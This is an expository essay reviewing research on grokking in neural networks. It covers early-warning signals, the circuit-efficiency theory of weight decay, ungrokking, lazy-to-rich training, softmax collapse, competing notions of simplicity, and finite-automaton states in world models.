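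Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, extended the search beyond arithmetic. Xu's measure is the difference between the parameters a network reaches when it is updated on two batches of training examples in one order and then in the opposite order. A large difference means that the loss curves sharply around the network's current position. The measure rose before generalisation in 11 of 12 grokking runs on SCAN, where a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and in all 15 grokking runs on a task where it counts how many brackets are still open at each point in a string. A second signal, based on the path of the weights during training, came before generalisation on the bracket task but after it on SCAN.

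The bracket task has a simple hidden state, the number of open brackets, and many different strings lead to the same number. The network trained on only 50 strings but eventually predicted that number correctly for nearly all of 5,000 new strings. Grokking can therefore occur on a task that involves tracking a state, at least when the state is a single small number and the training data include it as the answer.

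### A real forecast, and what it needed

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, objects that researchers in this area rarely score their signals as forecasts. A fair test would fix the forecasting rule in advance, apply it to new runs, and include runs in which the ability never appears. Howe applied such standards to 466 grokking runs, and few detectors did well. Forecasts based on the parameter norm lost all their lead when a change in the training method broke the usual link between the norm and generalisation. In one collection of algorithmic tasks, some networks formed the relevant internal structure but never generalised. No detector could keep false alarms to 5% in that collection, because these networks showed stronger signs of progress than the successful ones did before they generalised.

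Howe had more success with small language models. Howe studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A comes up again. Induction relies on an attention unit that looks back at the previous token, and this unit forms first. In 30 runs that differed only in their random seed, a threshold on that unit gave a median warning of 975 steps before the ability appeared, about 15% of the time it took to appear. Howe then kept the rule fixed and tested it on new set-ups. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

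The rule failed in a language where looking back one token is useful even without induction. It wrongly predicted induction in all ten runs where induction could not develop. Also requiring an early change in behaviour eliminated these false predictions. The method does forecast induction before it appears, but it worked because researchers already knew from other networks how induction is built.

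### What to measure in a world model

Test accuracy is the wrong measure to forecast for a world model, because some models, such as the taxi models, already do well on it. If one of them were forming a coherent internal map, it would start making fewer compression and distinction errors.

In the town with three junctions, a progress measure should find the model's internal activity after "east" and after "east, east, west" becoming more alike, since both drives end at B, while its activity at A and at B stays apart. Golwala's ratio could measure this if the groups were states instead of answers. The researchers would have to know the true states, which they do for streets and board games but not for most text. (A later section comes to indicators for the taxi models themselves.)

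Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found that a taxi model could contain an accurate map and still produce routes that implied impossible streets. The measure would therefore also have to show whether the model's predictions use the map. Restricted and excluded loss could in principle be adapted for this. Researchers would keep only the activity that encodes the current junction and test how well the model chooses its next turn, then remove that activity and test how well it still does on its training routes.

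Excluded loss works for modular addition because the algorithm uses only a few frequencies, while the memorised answers are spread over all of them. Heuristics may be harder to separate from a general solution. In the Othello model, heuristics help to work out which player owns each square. Deleting the model's representation of the board would ruin its predictions whether a general algorithm or a bag of heuristics had produced that representation, so excluded loss would be high in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to examine how the model computes the board and check whether that method still works in positions where the usual heuristics fail.

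## Why weight decay can favour the general algorithm

In the modular addition network, the general circuit kept growing for thousands of epochs after the network had memorised the correct answer to every training pair. According to Premise 2, this happened because of a lasting pressure towards simpler solutions. Varma, Shah and colleagues turned this idea into a theory with testable predictions in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They propose that weight decay supplies the pressure, and that the simpler solution is the one that needs smaller weights.

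### Why a perfect score does not end training

Varma and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

L = L_CE + (α/2)·P²

where L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, P is the parameter norm and α sets the strength of weight decay. The last term produces the shrinking step introduced at the start.

Once a network gets every training answer right, it can still lower its cross-entropy by scaling up all its logits by the same factor, which makes it more confident. With 113 possible answers, the loss is 0.56 if the right answer's logit is 5 higher than every other, and 0.005 if it is 10 higher. But larger logits usually require larger weights, which the weight decay term penalises. Training settles where a small increase in the logits would raise the penalty by as much as it lowers the cross-entropy.

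Suppose the network contains a memorising circuit and a general circuit, and both give the right answers on the training data. Their logits add up, so either can make the network confident in those answers. The circuits differ in efficiency, meaning the size of the logit each produces for a given parameter norm. If the general circuit is more efficient, training can lower the total loss by shrinking the memorising circuit and strengthening the general one. This leaves the training answers the same but changes the answers on unseen data, where the two circuits disagree.

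Varma and colleagues argue that three conditions are enough to produce grokking: the network can form both a general circuit and a memorising one, the general circuit is more efficient, and training builds it more slowly. In their account, the network memorises first because the memorising circuit develops faster, then shifts to the general circuit because it is more efficient.

### A simulation with two lookup tables

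To check that these ingredients suffice, the team built a model with no neural network in it. It has two fixed lookup tables. The general table gives a logit of 1 to the right answer for every input, including the test inputs. The memorising table does the same for the training inputs but gives its 1 to a wrong answer on each test input. Training adjusts only how strongly each table counts:

logits = w_G × (general table) + w_M × (memorising table)

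A test input therefore gets the right answer once w_G exceeds w_M.

The team controlled the speed of learning by making each weight the product of two numbers. The first starts at 0, and the second starts at 1 for the memorising table and 0.005 for the general one. Each number's slope is proportional to the other number, so the weight grows slowly when the second number starts small. Each table has a base norm, which is its parameter norm when its weight is 1. A table with a lower base norm is more efficient.

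| Run | Base norm, general table | Base norm, memorising table | Starting value, general table | Loss on test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | high, then falls late |
| General table less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | stays high |
| Both tables equally fast | 1 | 2 | 1 | falls at once |

With all three ingredients, the general table hardly grew until about step 2,500, then replaced the memorising table while the total norm fell. When the general table was no more efficient than the memorising one, it never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, the general one was at least as strong throughout, so there was no delay. The team did not simulate a task without a general table, but the random Latin squares described earlier are such a task, and networks trained on them memorised without generalising.

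The memorising table keeps a small share of the weight. In this simulation, a table with weight w and base norm P has a squared norm of w^(5/3)·P². Reaching a combined weight of 9 takes a squared norm of about 156 with the memorising table alone and about 39 with the general table alone. The minimum is 36, from a mixture of 8 parts general to 1 part memorising. A little memorising lowers the total because the squared norm rises faster than the weight, so the first unit of weight from either table adds little. Varma and colleagues prove that under a different rule for how the squared norm grows with weight, the more efficient circuit ends up with all the weight.

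The tables are hard-coded, so the simulation cannot show that real networks meet the three conditions. In particular, it assumes that the general solution is more efficient.

### The critical dataset size

The general circuit should be more efficient because it doesn't have to change as the training data grow. It already predicts each new example correctly, so it can keep the same logits and the same norm. A memorising circuit nearly always has to change to fit a new example, which usually requires more norm, so its efficiency falls as the data grow.

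Suppose, for illustration, that reaching a certain level of confidence takes a squared norm of 0.5 for each memorised example, and 400 for the general rule however many examples there are.

| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of the general rule | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 400 | memorising |
| 800 | 400 | 400 | equal |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 400 | general rule |

Here 800 is the critical dataset size, the amount of training data at which the two kinds of circuit are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues expect a network to grok when its dataset is well above this size, and to keep its memorised answers, however long it trains, when the dataset is well below it. Some tasks may have too few possible inputs for the general circuit ever to become the more efficient one.

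The strength of weight decay should not affect this threshold. Doubling the decay doubles the penalty on both solutions, so whichever had the smaller penalty still does. Stronger decay should only make the replacement faster.

### Testing the theory

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions, mainly on one-layer transformers that add modulo 113.

They first tested how efficiency changes with the size of the dataset. To get networks that only memorise, they gave the training pairs random answers, so there was no rule to learn. To get networks that only use the general algorithm, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the waves of the Fourier algorithm. As predicted, memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logit when they had more examples to store, while general networks needed the same norm whatever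 the size of the dataset. Individual runs varied a lot, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some general ones. The team suspects that the starting weights determine which version of a circuit a network learns, such as which key frequencies a general circuit uses, and that some versions are less efficient than others.

Varma and colleagues also made the more surprising prediction that a network could lose the general algorithm after learning it, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table until the networks got every answer right, then continued training them on only a small part of it. If enough examples remained, the networks kept the general algorithm. Below a certain number, their accuracy on the removed pairs fell almost to zero, while they still got every remaining pair right.

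Ungrokking is strong evidence for the theory because it is hard to explain otherwise. If networks memorise first only because the general algorithm is hard to find, they should keep that algorithm once they have it. Older research on catastrophic forgetting had shown that networks lose skills when they train on something new, but these networks were not trained on any new data.

The third prediction concerned the strength of weight decay. When the team repeated the ungrokking experiment with different strengths, the drop came at almost exactly the same dataset size each time. This also held for most of the nine other tasks they tried.

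The last, more tentative prediction was that a network trained on a dataset near the critical size might settle on a mixture of the two circuits and generalise only partly, which the team calls semi-grokking. The theory also allows the network to end up using only one circuit, so finding no mixtures would not have refuted it. The team trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training, including one with a final test accuracy of 83%.

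Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised completely. One network, trained on 1,532 pairs, reached an accuracy of about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then its parameter norm suddenly dropped and its accuracy rose to 100%. The team guesses that training had produced a more efficient general circuit that took longer to learn, and that many of the six semi-grokking runs would also have generalised fully with more time.

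These results also complicate the idea of a single critical size. A network that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, but networks that started with the general algorithm fell to about 70% only when their data was cut to between 800 and 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues accept that the critical size is an oversimplified concept, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds. In the ungrokking runs, the networks that began with the general algorithm also ended with a lower training loss than networks trained from scratch on the same data. Training from scratch had therefore missed a better solution, so a pressure towards efficient circuits can exist without being enough to reach the most efficient one.

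### How long the replacement takes

In 2026 several researchers tried to turn this picture into formulas for the delay. The simplest treats the delay as the time weight decay needs to shrink a large memorising solution to the size of a general one. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive the law

delay ≈ (1/γ)·ln(V_mem / V_post)

up to a constant factor. V_mem is the squared parameter norm when the network has memorised its data, V_post is the squared norm after it has generalised, and γ is the fraction by which the squared norm shrinks at each step.

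With the learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1 that Power and colleagues mostly used, weight decay multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step. Acting alone, it would halve a weight in ln 0.5 / ln 0.999 ≈ 693 steps and the squared norm in about 346.

In the team's runs on addition modulo 97, the average squared norm was 4,297 at memorisation and 307 after generalisation, a 14-fold drop. Weight decay alone would take about 1,320 steps to shrink the norm this much, which matches the team's prediction of 1,322. The networks generalised after 950 steps, presumably before their norm had finished falling. Across 49 runs with seven different moduli, predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. In a separate set of 60 runs, the formula was off by 35% on average and overestimated the delay in 57.

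Truong and colleagues found that the squared norm shrank by about 0.14% per step. They compare this with a nominal rate of 0.1% and attribute the excess to their optimiser, AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. But decay of 0.1% in the weights reduces their squared norm by 0.2%, so the measured rate is slower than pure decay, as one would expect if the cross-entropy loss is counteracting the decay of some weights.

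The law applies only if the network first reaches a memorising solution with a larger norm than the general one. With plain gradient descent at the same settings, weight decay drove the weights towards zero before the network could memorise anything. In another test, networks had to find the three relevant bits in a longer string. They generalised no later than they fitted their training data, and their norm grew afterwards. The formula also takes the norm of the general solution as given, so we cannot use it to find out whether an untested task has a general solution.

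A broader but less theoretical formula comes from Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, who tried 384 combinations of settings on simple networks without attention. The tasks were addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that did not break down, 297 generalised, and their timing roughly followed

T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

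where T is the number of steps until test accuracy passes 95%, H is the width of the network, D is the fraction of the table used for training, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Doubling the data makes generalisation come about four times sooner. Doubling the weight decay makes it come about 1.6 times sooner, and doubling the width only 1.2 times. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of T.

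Truong and colleagues and Kataria both find that stronger weight decay speeds up generalisation, but less than proportionally. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut the average time to generalise from 12,700 steps to 2,100, a factor of six. Kataria's exponent gives a factor of 4.4 for the same change. Under the norm-separation law, the delay should fall by a factor of ten if the norms stay the same. The smaller factors don't necessarily contradict the law, because stronger decay also changes the norm that the network reaches while memorising.

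### Model size as a race

The theory requires the general circuit to be slower to learn, but Varma and colleagues do not explain why. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, show that which circuit is learned first can depend on the size of the network. They trained small transformers on half of the modular division table and recorded how many epochs the models took to generalise. To measure how long memorising alone would take, they also trained transformers of the same sizes on random data containing an equal amount of information.

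Both times fall as networks get bigger, but the time to memorise falls more steeply at first. Their fitted formulas give these approximate values for division modulo 113.

| Parameters | Epochs to generalise | Epochs to memorise equivalent random data |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 170 | 880 |
| 500,000 | 45 | 16 |

The smaller network has more than enough parameters to memorise the training answers. Song and Ye estimate that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so about 55,000 parameters would hold all the answers. The smaller network generalises without a delay because it learns the rule before it has had time to memorise them. Grokking occurs in the larger network because it memorises the answers first and learns the rule later.

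For ten moduli, the network size at which the two times cross closely tracked the size at which all ten random seeds began to show a delay (a rank correlation of 0.988), though the delay typically began at about a third fewer parameters. The two measurements are not fully independent, since the time to generalise comes from the same runs as the delay. Extending the formulas to larger moduli, which come with more training data, gave a better test. The formulas predicted that no network size would grok consistently beyond a modulus of about 168. Song and Ye found five exceptions at moduli of 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. At 199, most runs generalised with no delay.

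A network that does not grok may never have found the general algorithm, or it may have found it so quickly that it had no memorised answers to replace.

### Is there a minimum weight decay?

Varma and colleagues expect the strength of weight decay to affect how quickly a network switches from memorising to generalising, but not which solution it ends up with. A finding by Kataria seems to contradict this. Kataria reports a sharp boundary at a weight decay of about 1. At or above it nearly all networks generalised, whereas at 0.1 fewer than 60% did. Kataria conjectures that memorising is stable below the boundary, so a network would keep its memorised answers however long it trained.

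Kataria's own data do not support so strict a boundary. Some settings well below it generalised with all five random seeds. One, with a weight decay of 0.3, took about 1,400 steps on average, and another, with 0.1, took about 13,000. A run counts as a failure if it had not generalised within 150,000 steps. In a separate statistical analysis, Kataria treats the 59 such runs as unfinished, which is more accurate.

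Other experiments support the same conclusion. Truong and colleagues trained transformers with a weight decay of 0.1, and all ten runs generalised. With a weight decay of 0.01, none did within 15,000 steps, but at that strength decay alone would shrink each weight by only about 14% in that time, and would take 69,000 steps to halve it. For some moduli, Song and Ye found consistent delayed generalisation at every weight decay they tried from 0 to 1, though their networks used dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and also discourages overfitting.

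Some of Kataria's failures probably happened because training stopped too soon. If we start from the setting that took 13,000 steps and apply Kataria's exponents, the same network with 30% of the table and a learning rate of 0.001 should need about 64,000 steps. The formula is sometimes wrong by a factor of three, so some runs of this kind would need more than 150,000.

But slow shrinking can't be the whole explanation. Even at that learning rate and a weight decay of 0.1, decay alone halves a weight every 6,900 steps, which allows more than twenty halvings in 150,000 steps. In the runs that failed, either the general circuit was very slow to form or something else kept the memorised answers in place. Training those 59 networks for longer would help to distinguish these explanations. For now, the boundary describes only what happens within 150,000 steps, so it does not refute the claim that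 the critical dataset size is independent of weight decay. The best evidence for that claim is still the ungrokking experiment, where the networks already had the general circuit and did not need time to form it.

Too much weight decay also prevents grokking, so raising it does not always make networks generalise sooner. In the sweep by Truong and colleagues, only three of ten networks generalised at a weight decay of 2, all of them very late, and none did at 5.

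### What the theory leaves out

For small networks that learn arithmetic with weight decay, premise 2 has good support. Varma and colleagues predicted that cutting the training data would make networks lose the general algorithm, and it did. But they call the theory incomplete because grokking also happens without weight decay, and they suspect gradient descent itself has a similar effect. They consider only one constraint on a network, its parameter norm, but circuits may also interfere with one another or compete for space in the network's internal activity.

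Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation assumes there are no circuits between the memorising ones, which training builds quickly but which need a large norm, and the general ones, which it builds slowly but which need a smaller norm. The gap between the two makes the change sudden. This assumption is the explanation's most important limit for sequence models. A language model has to handle spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the team expects its circuits to have a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, with heuristics as obvious candidates for the middle of that range.

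Efficiency is also harder to define in a language model. In modular addition, the two circuits give the same answers on the training data, so we can compare how much norm each needs to produce them. In a language model, a circuit may handle only part of the task or get some training examples wrong, so circuits can differ in accuracy as well as norm. Training then has to trade accuracy against norm, and a smaller norm alone no longer determines which circuit it favours.

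## Transitions without weight decay, and what "simpler" means

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation of grokking, because the best-known run of 2022 had none. Yet it seems indispensable in some set-ups. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) describes networks that learn modular addition and multiplication together. They generalised after about 13,000 steps with a weight decay of 1 and after about 98,000 with 0.1, but never without weight decay. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that tiny networks learning addition modulo 10 grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 90% with a weight decay of 0.1, and in none with 1.

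Researchers have proposed several other explanations. They differ over why the network waits and what finally makes it change.

### Large initial weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace the delay in generalisation to networks that start training with weights that are too large. They trained networks while holding the parameter norm fixed at different values. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is shaped like an L, high for small norms and close to zero beyond some point. The test loss is shaped like a U, lowest in a middle band. A network that starts above this band can fit its training data without entering it. After that, the training loss barely changes the weights, so the network generalises only later, once weight decay, or some weaker pressure of the same kind, has shrunk them.

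To test this, the team tried to cause grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images that networks normally learn without delay. They cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and made the initial weights several times larger than usual. The network then fitted its training images quickly but became accurate on new ones much later. Larger initial weights also produced a milder delay on film reviews, and a late drop in test loss on a task about molecules, where the network had no weight decay.

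The team also removed grokking from modular addition by starting a transformer at 0.8 times its usual norm and resetting the norm to that value after every step. Training and test accuracy rose almost together. The norm never fell in this run, so a network can learn the general algorithm without shrinking its weights.

### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain why large initial weights cause a delay. A feature is a quantity that the network computes from its input, such as the cosine coordinates in the modular addition network. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the features stay almost as they were at the random start, and training only changes how the network combines them. The output is then approximately

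f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

where w₀ stands for the starting parameters and ∇f for how strongly the output responds to a small change in each of them. In rich training, the features themselves change. Kumar and colleagues propose that a grokking network first fits its data lazily and learns useful features later.

One of their tasks was to predict the square of a weighted sum of D numbers. The number of examples needed grows like D² for a lazy network, but only like D for a network that learns features. Between these two amounts, a network can generalise only by learning features, and it groks if it learns them late.

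The team controlled laziness directly by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change. Raising the constant lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. This held on MNIST and on the transformer Nanda and colleagues studied, without any change to the initial weight norm. Large initial weights are therefore only one of several ways to make training lazy.

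Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It grokked while its parameter norm rose, which contradicts any theory that requires the norm to fall. However, the network trained on 90% of the addition table, far more than in most grokking experiments.

There is also a mathematical reason why lazy training fails in modular addition. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that a shuffled addition table is no harder for a network than the real one. No fixed set of features can suit all the shuffled tables. They proved that a lazy network therefore needs a constant share of all possible examples, however large the modulus. With fewer, its squared error is at least half what it would be if it always output zero, though it might still give the right answer the highest score. Networks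 that fit the data while keeping their largest weight small need a smaller share as the modulus grows. In their experiments, the features changed far more after the network had fitted its training data than before.

This explains why the network must change its features, but not what makes it do so once it fits the training data. Mohamadi and colleagues used a tiny penalty on the largest weight, to imitate a tendency of the common training method Adam. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that large initial weights with a small weight decay are enough to cause grokking in several set-ups. It suggests that other pressures late in training could have the same effect, though perhaps less abruptly. In the modulo 23 run, which used squared error, the pressure may have come from the small remaining training loss.

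### When rounding errors stop training

These accounts do not explain why so many networks need weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that without weight decay, rounding errors can stop training before the network generalises.

Prieto and colleagues found that soon after a network fits its training data, most of each training step goes into scaling up the logits, especially in the last layers. The logits grow until the computer can no longer calculate the softmax accurately, which the team calls softmax collapse. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one's logit is 17 higher. After dividing through by the right answer's term, the softmax's denominator is 1 + exp(−17), where exp(−17) is about 0.00000004. The usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds this sum to exactly 1, so the computed loss and its slope with respect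 to the right answer's logit are both zero.

They first tested the idea by changing the precision of the arithmetic. Networks that had begun to generalise without weight decay stopped when the collapse began, and this happened later with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. The team then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

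Trained without weight decay on 40% of the table for addition modulo 113, a network with the ordinary softmax stayed at chance accuracy on unseen pairs. With the new function in place of softmax, the network grokked, although its weight norm increased substantially.

In another experiment, the team removed the part of each training step that pointed along the current weights and so only rescaled them. With this change, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without a period of overfitting. On this account, weight decay helps because it counteracts the scaling and keeps the logits small enough for floating-point arithmetic.

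Preventing the collapse removes an obstacle to the general solution, but it doesn't explain why training then moves towards it. One possible explanation involves the margin, which is how far the right answer's logit exceeds the next highest. Mohamadi and colleagues draw on an earlier proof about a broad class of networks trained with cross-entropy and no weight penalty. In these networks, the norm of the weights grows without limit, but the proportions between the weights tend towards a solution with a large margin for its norm, where the margin is that of the training example with the smallest lead. This is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by an efficient circuit. A rising norm therefore refutes the idea that the norm must shrink for training to reach efficient circuits, but not the idea that training favours them.

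### Grokking with no competing circuits

Delayed generalisation also occurs in models too simple to contain both a memorising circuit and a general one. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, analyse a classifier with a single parameter, a threshold b. The classifier puts numbers above b in one class and numbers below b in the other.

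Suppose that all members of the upper class lie above 0.5 and all members of the lower class lie below −0.5. The threshold starts at 1.9, and the lowest upper-class number in the training data happens to be 2. The classifier gets all its training examples right but is wrong about unseen numbers between 0.5 and 1.9. Its squared error is not zero, however, and keeps pulling the threshold towards the average of the training inputs, m:

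b(t) = m + (1.9 − m)·exp(−t)

If m is 0.1, the threshold passes 0.5 at t = ln(1.8/0.4) ≈ 1.5, and the classifier makes no mistakes after that, so it has grokked without any penalty on its parameter.

If m is 0.8, the threshold settles at 0.8 and some unseen numbers remain misclassified. Whether a penalty fixes this depends on its form. The usual penalty on the square of the parameter, with a strength of 0.4, lowers the threshold to 0.8/1.4 = 0.57, which is still too high. A penalty of the same strength on the parameter's absolute value lowers it by 0.4, to 0.4, and the classifier succeeds. Žunkovič and Ilievski found more generally that the absolute-value penalty made grokking faster and more likely.

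Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict a new case from its similarity to known ones. For linear regression, they had to use only two training examples and start the model with nearly all its weight on three irrelevant features. Grokking disappeared in both kinds of model when they removed the penalty on complexity. Unlike the threshold classifier, the linear model had enough weights to fit its examples exactly, so presumably no training error remained to keep changing those weights.

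In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), Kim solves a linear case exactly. Moving the weights in some directions leaves every training prediction unchanged. Only weight decay acts in those directions, so it sets the slow rate at which the test error falls. These cases confirm that a late rise in accuracy is weak evidence for a change of algorithm, since it can come from one number drifting past a threshold.

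### Four meanings of "simple"

Premise 2 refers to a pressure towards simpler solutions, but researchers measure simplicity in at least four ways.

**Small norm.** Because the parameter norm squares each weight, it penalises one large weight more than several small ones with the same total.

**Sparsity and low rank.** A sparse solution has few nonzero weights. A matrix has low rank if every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows. For example, a multiplication table for 1 to 100 has 10,000 entries but a rank of 1, because every row is a multiple of the first. The number of nonzero weights and the rank are hard to minimise directly during training, so researchers penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values for sparsity and the sum of the matrix's singular values for rank. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions.

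Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained networks on addition modulo 97 with each substitute for weight decay. The networks grokked with either one, and the usual norm rose during grokking when the sparsity penalty was used. They also proved that if such a penalty favours the general solution, the delay is proportional to 1/(αβ), where α is the learning rate and β is the strength of the penalty.

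**Short description.** The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A table of memorised answers saves nothing by this measure, because it is as long as the data it stores. The related principle of minimum description length prefers the model M with the smallest total

H(D | M) + C(M)

where C(M) is the length of the model's description and H(D | M) is the length of whatever is still needed to reconstruct the data D from the model's predictions.

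No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) used this method to measure the complexity of networks in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. Much of the detail in a network's weights is noise left over from its random start, so they first rounded the weights and lowered the rank of the matrices as far as they could without changing the training loss much. They then compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor. The compressed size rose while networks memorised and fell as they generalised. In networks trained without weight decay or any other penalty, the size stayed high and the networks never generalised.

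DeMoss and colleagues argue that a small norm does not guarantee a short description, because a small weight can still store a lot of information in its later decimal places. But their measure of complexity depends on how they simplify the weights before compressing them. It stayed nearly flat when they compressed the raw weights, and with rounding alone it did not show the rise and fall in some networks trained with weight decay.

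A solution is degenerate if many changes to its parameters hardly affect the loss. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures this by the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^c, where c is the local learning coefficient. A lower c means a more degenerate, and in this sense simpler, solution.

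With one parameter w and the loss w², the values of w with loss at most ε form an interval of width 2ε^(1/2), so c is 1/2. With the loss w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), so c is 1/4. If ε is 0.0001, the intervals are 0.02 and 0.2 wide. A parameter that does not affect the loss adds nothing to c. So c is like half the number of parameters that affect the loss, except that some parameters count only partially, as w does when the loss is w⁴.

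The theory applies to Bayesian learning, which weighs all parameter settings against the data at once. With n examples, it favours the kind of solution with the lowest value of

n·L + c·ln n

where L is the average training loss. If two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower c wins. Gradient descent follows a single path through the possible settings, so it may not share this preference.

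### Where the definitions disagree

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the true rule is to output x₁. The only training example has inputs (2, 1) and answer 2. Every pair of weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits this example.

| | (0.8, 0.4) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | 0.89 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Weights that are not zero | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Local learning coefficient | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
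| Prediction for inputs (1, 3), where the answer is 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The first solution has the smallest parameter norm, but it gets the new example wrong. The true rule has the smallest sum of absolute values. The true rule and a false one tie for the fewest nonzero weights, and all three solutions have the same local learning coefficient.

Gradient descent from zero reaches the weights (0.8, 0.4), and weight decay leaves them almost unchanged. A penalty on the weights' absolute values slowly moves them along the line of perfect fits to (1, 0), which is the true rule. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.00001, the model fits the example in about 20 steps and reaches the true rule in about a million. But if the true rule had been to double x₂, the same penalty would have moved the model away from it.

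Notsawo and colleagues studied a larger version with 100 weights, five of them nonzero, and 30 training examples. The absolute-value penalty produced grokking. They proved that weight decay alone cannot find the true weights in such problems when there are fewer examples than weights. In what they call "grokking without understanding", weight decay starting from large weights produced a sudden late drop in test error, but the model ended at the wrong solution.

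### What premise 2 can claim

For small networks, premise 2 holds in a broader form. Some pressure keeps acting after the network fits the training data, but it need not be weight decay or lower the weight norm. The clearest evidence is that penalties on squared weights, absolute weights and singular values have each caused late generalisation on tasks whose general solution incurs little of that penalty. Changing the initial weights or the output scale mainly affects how long generalisation is delayed, and preventing rounding errors lets training continue. When there is no penalty, the pressure probably comes from the remaining training loss, perhaps through the margin, but none of these experiments isolated it.

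A falling norm often accompanies the switch, but it can't be necessary, since networks have grokked while their norm rose. The fall in compressed size may also be only a by-product. DeMoss and colleagues designed a penalty that encourages low rank and combined it with weight decay. Networks trained this way grokked, and they compressed better than networks trained with weight decay alone, but weight decay causes grokking by itself on these tasks. The case for the local learning coefficient rests on theory and on measurements of finished runs.

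None of these experiments compared a coherent world model with a heuristic one, but we can guess from the definitions how each pressure would act. In the town with three junctions, an incoherent model might represent junction B twice. A pressure towards short descriptions should favour merging the copies, because one set of rules for leaving B is shorter than two. Weight decay is less reliable at favouring the merge, because it can favour spreading a job over several weights, as in the two-weight example.

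If the model has instead confused A with B, the same pressure works against coherence, because a map with two junctions is shorter than a map with three. Minimum description length favours separating them only if better predictions save more bits than the longer model adds. If the separation adds 1,000 bits to the model and saves a hundredth of a bit per route, it shortens the total description only after 100,000 routes. Similarly, under the Bayesian formula, a heuristic with a low coefficient and a slightly higher loss can be favoured until there is enough data. A pressure towards simplicity could therefore remove a duplicate junction, but whether the model separates two confused ones depends on how much the confusion raises the training loss.

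## How separate histories merge into the states of one model

A simplicity penalty might remove a duplicate junction from a model's map, but duplicates can also disappear without one. The clearest case is in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025). They trained small networks on a task that required tracking one hidden fact, and counted how many separate states the networks used for it as training progressed.

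### Finite automata

In the streaming parity task, a network reads 0s and 1s one at a time. After each digit, it should output 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if that number is even.

A deterministic finite automaton can describe such a task exactly. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state; a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and input symbol; and an output for each state. An automaton for parity needs only two states.

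| Current state | Output | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | 0 | Even | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Odd | Even |

On the string 1101, the automaton moves from even to odd, returns to even, stays there for the 0, and ends at odd, so it outputs 1. Each next state depends only on the current state and the next digit, so the automaton works on strings of any length.

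A network could also give every history a separate state. There are 2,046 strings of one to ten digits, and the empty string makes 2,047 histories. They form a tree in which each history branches into two longer ones. A tree with the right output at every point gets all of these strings right, but it has no output for an eleventh digit. The tree contains 1,024 even histories and 1,023 odd ones. Any two even histories give the same output after the same continuation, and so do any two odd ones. By the Myhill–Nerode criterion introduced earlier, the tree can therefore merge into two states.

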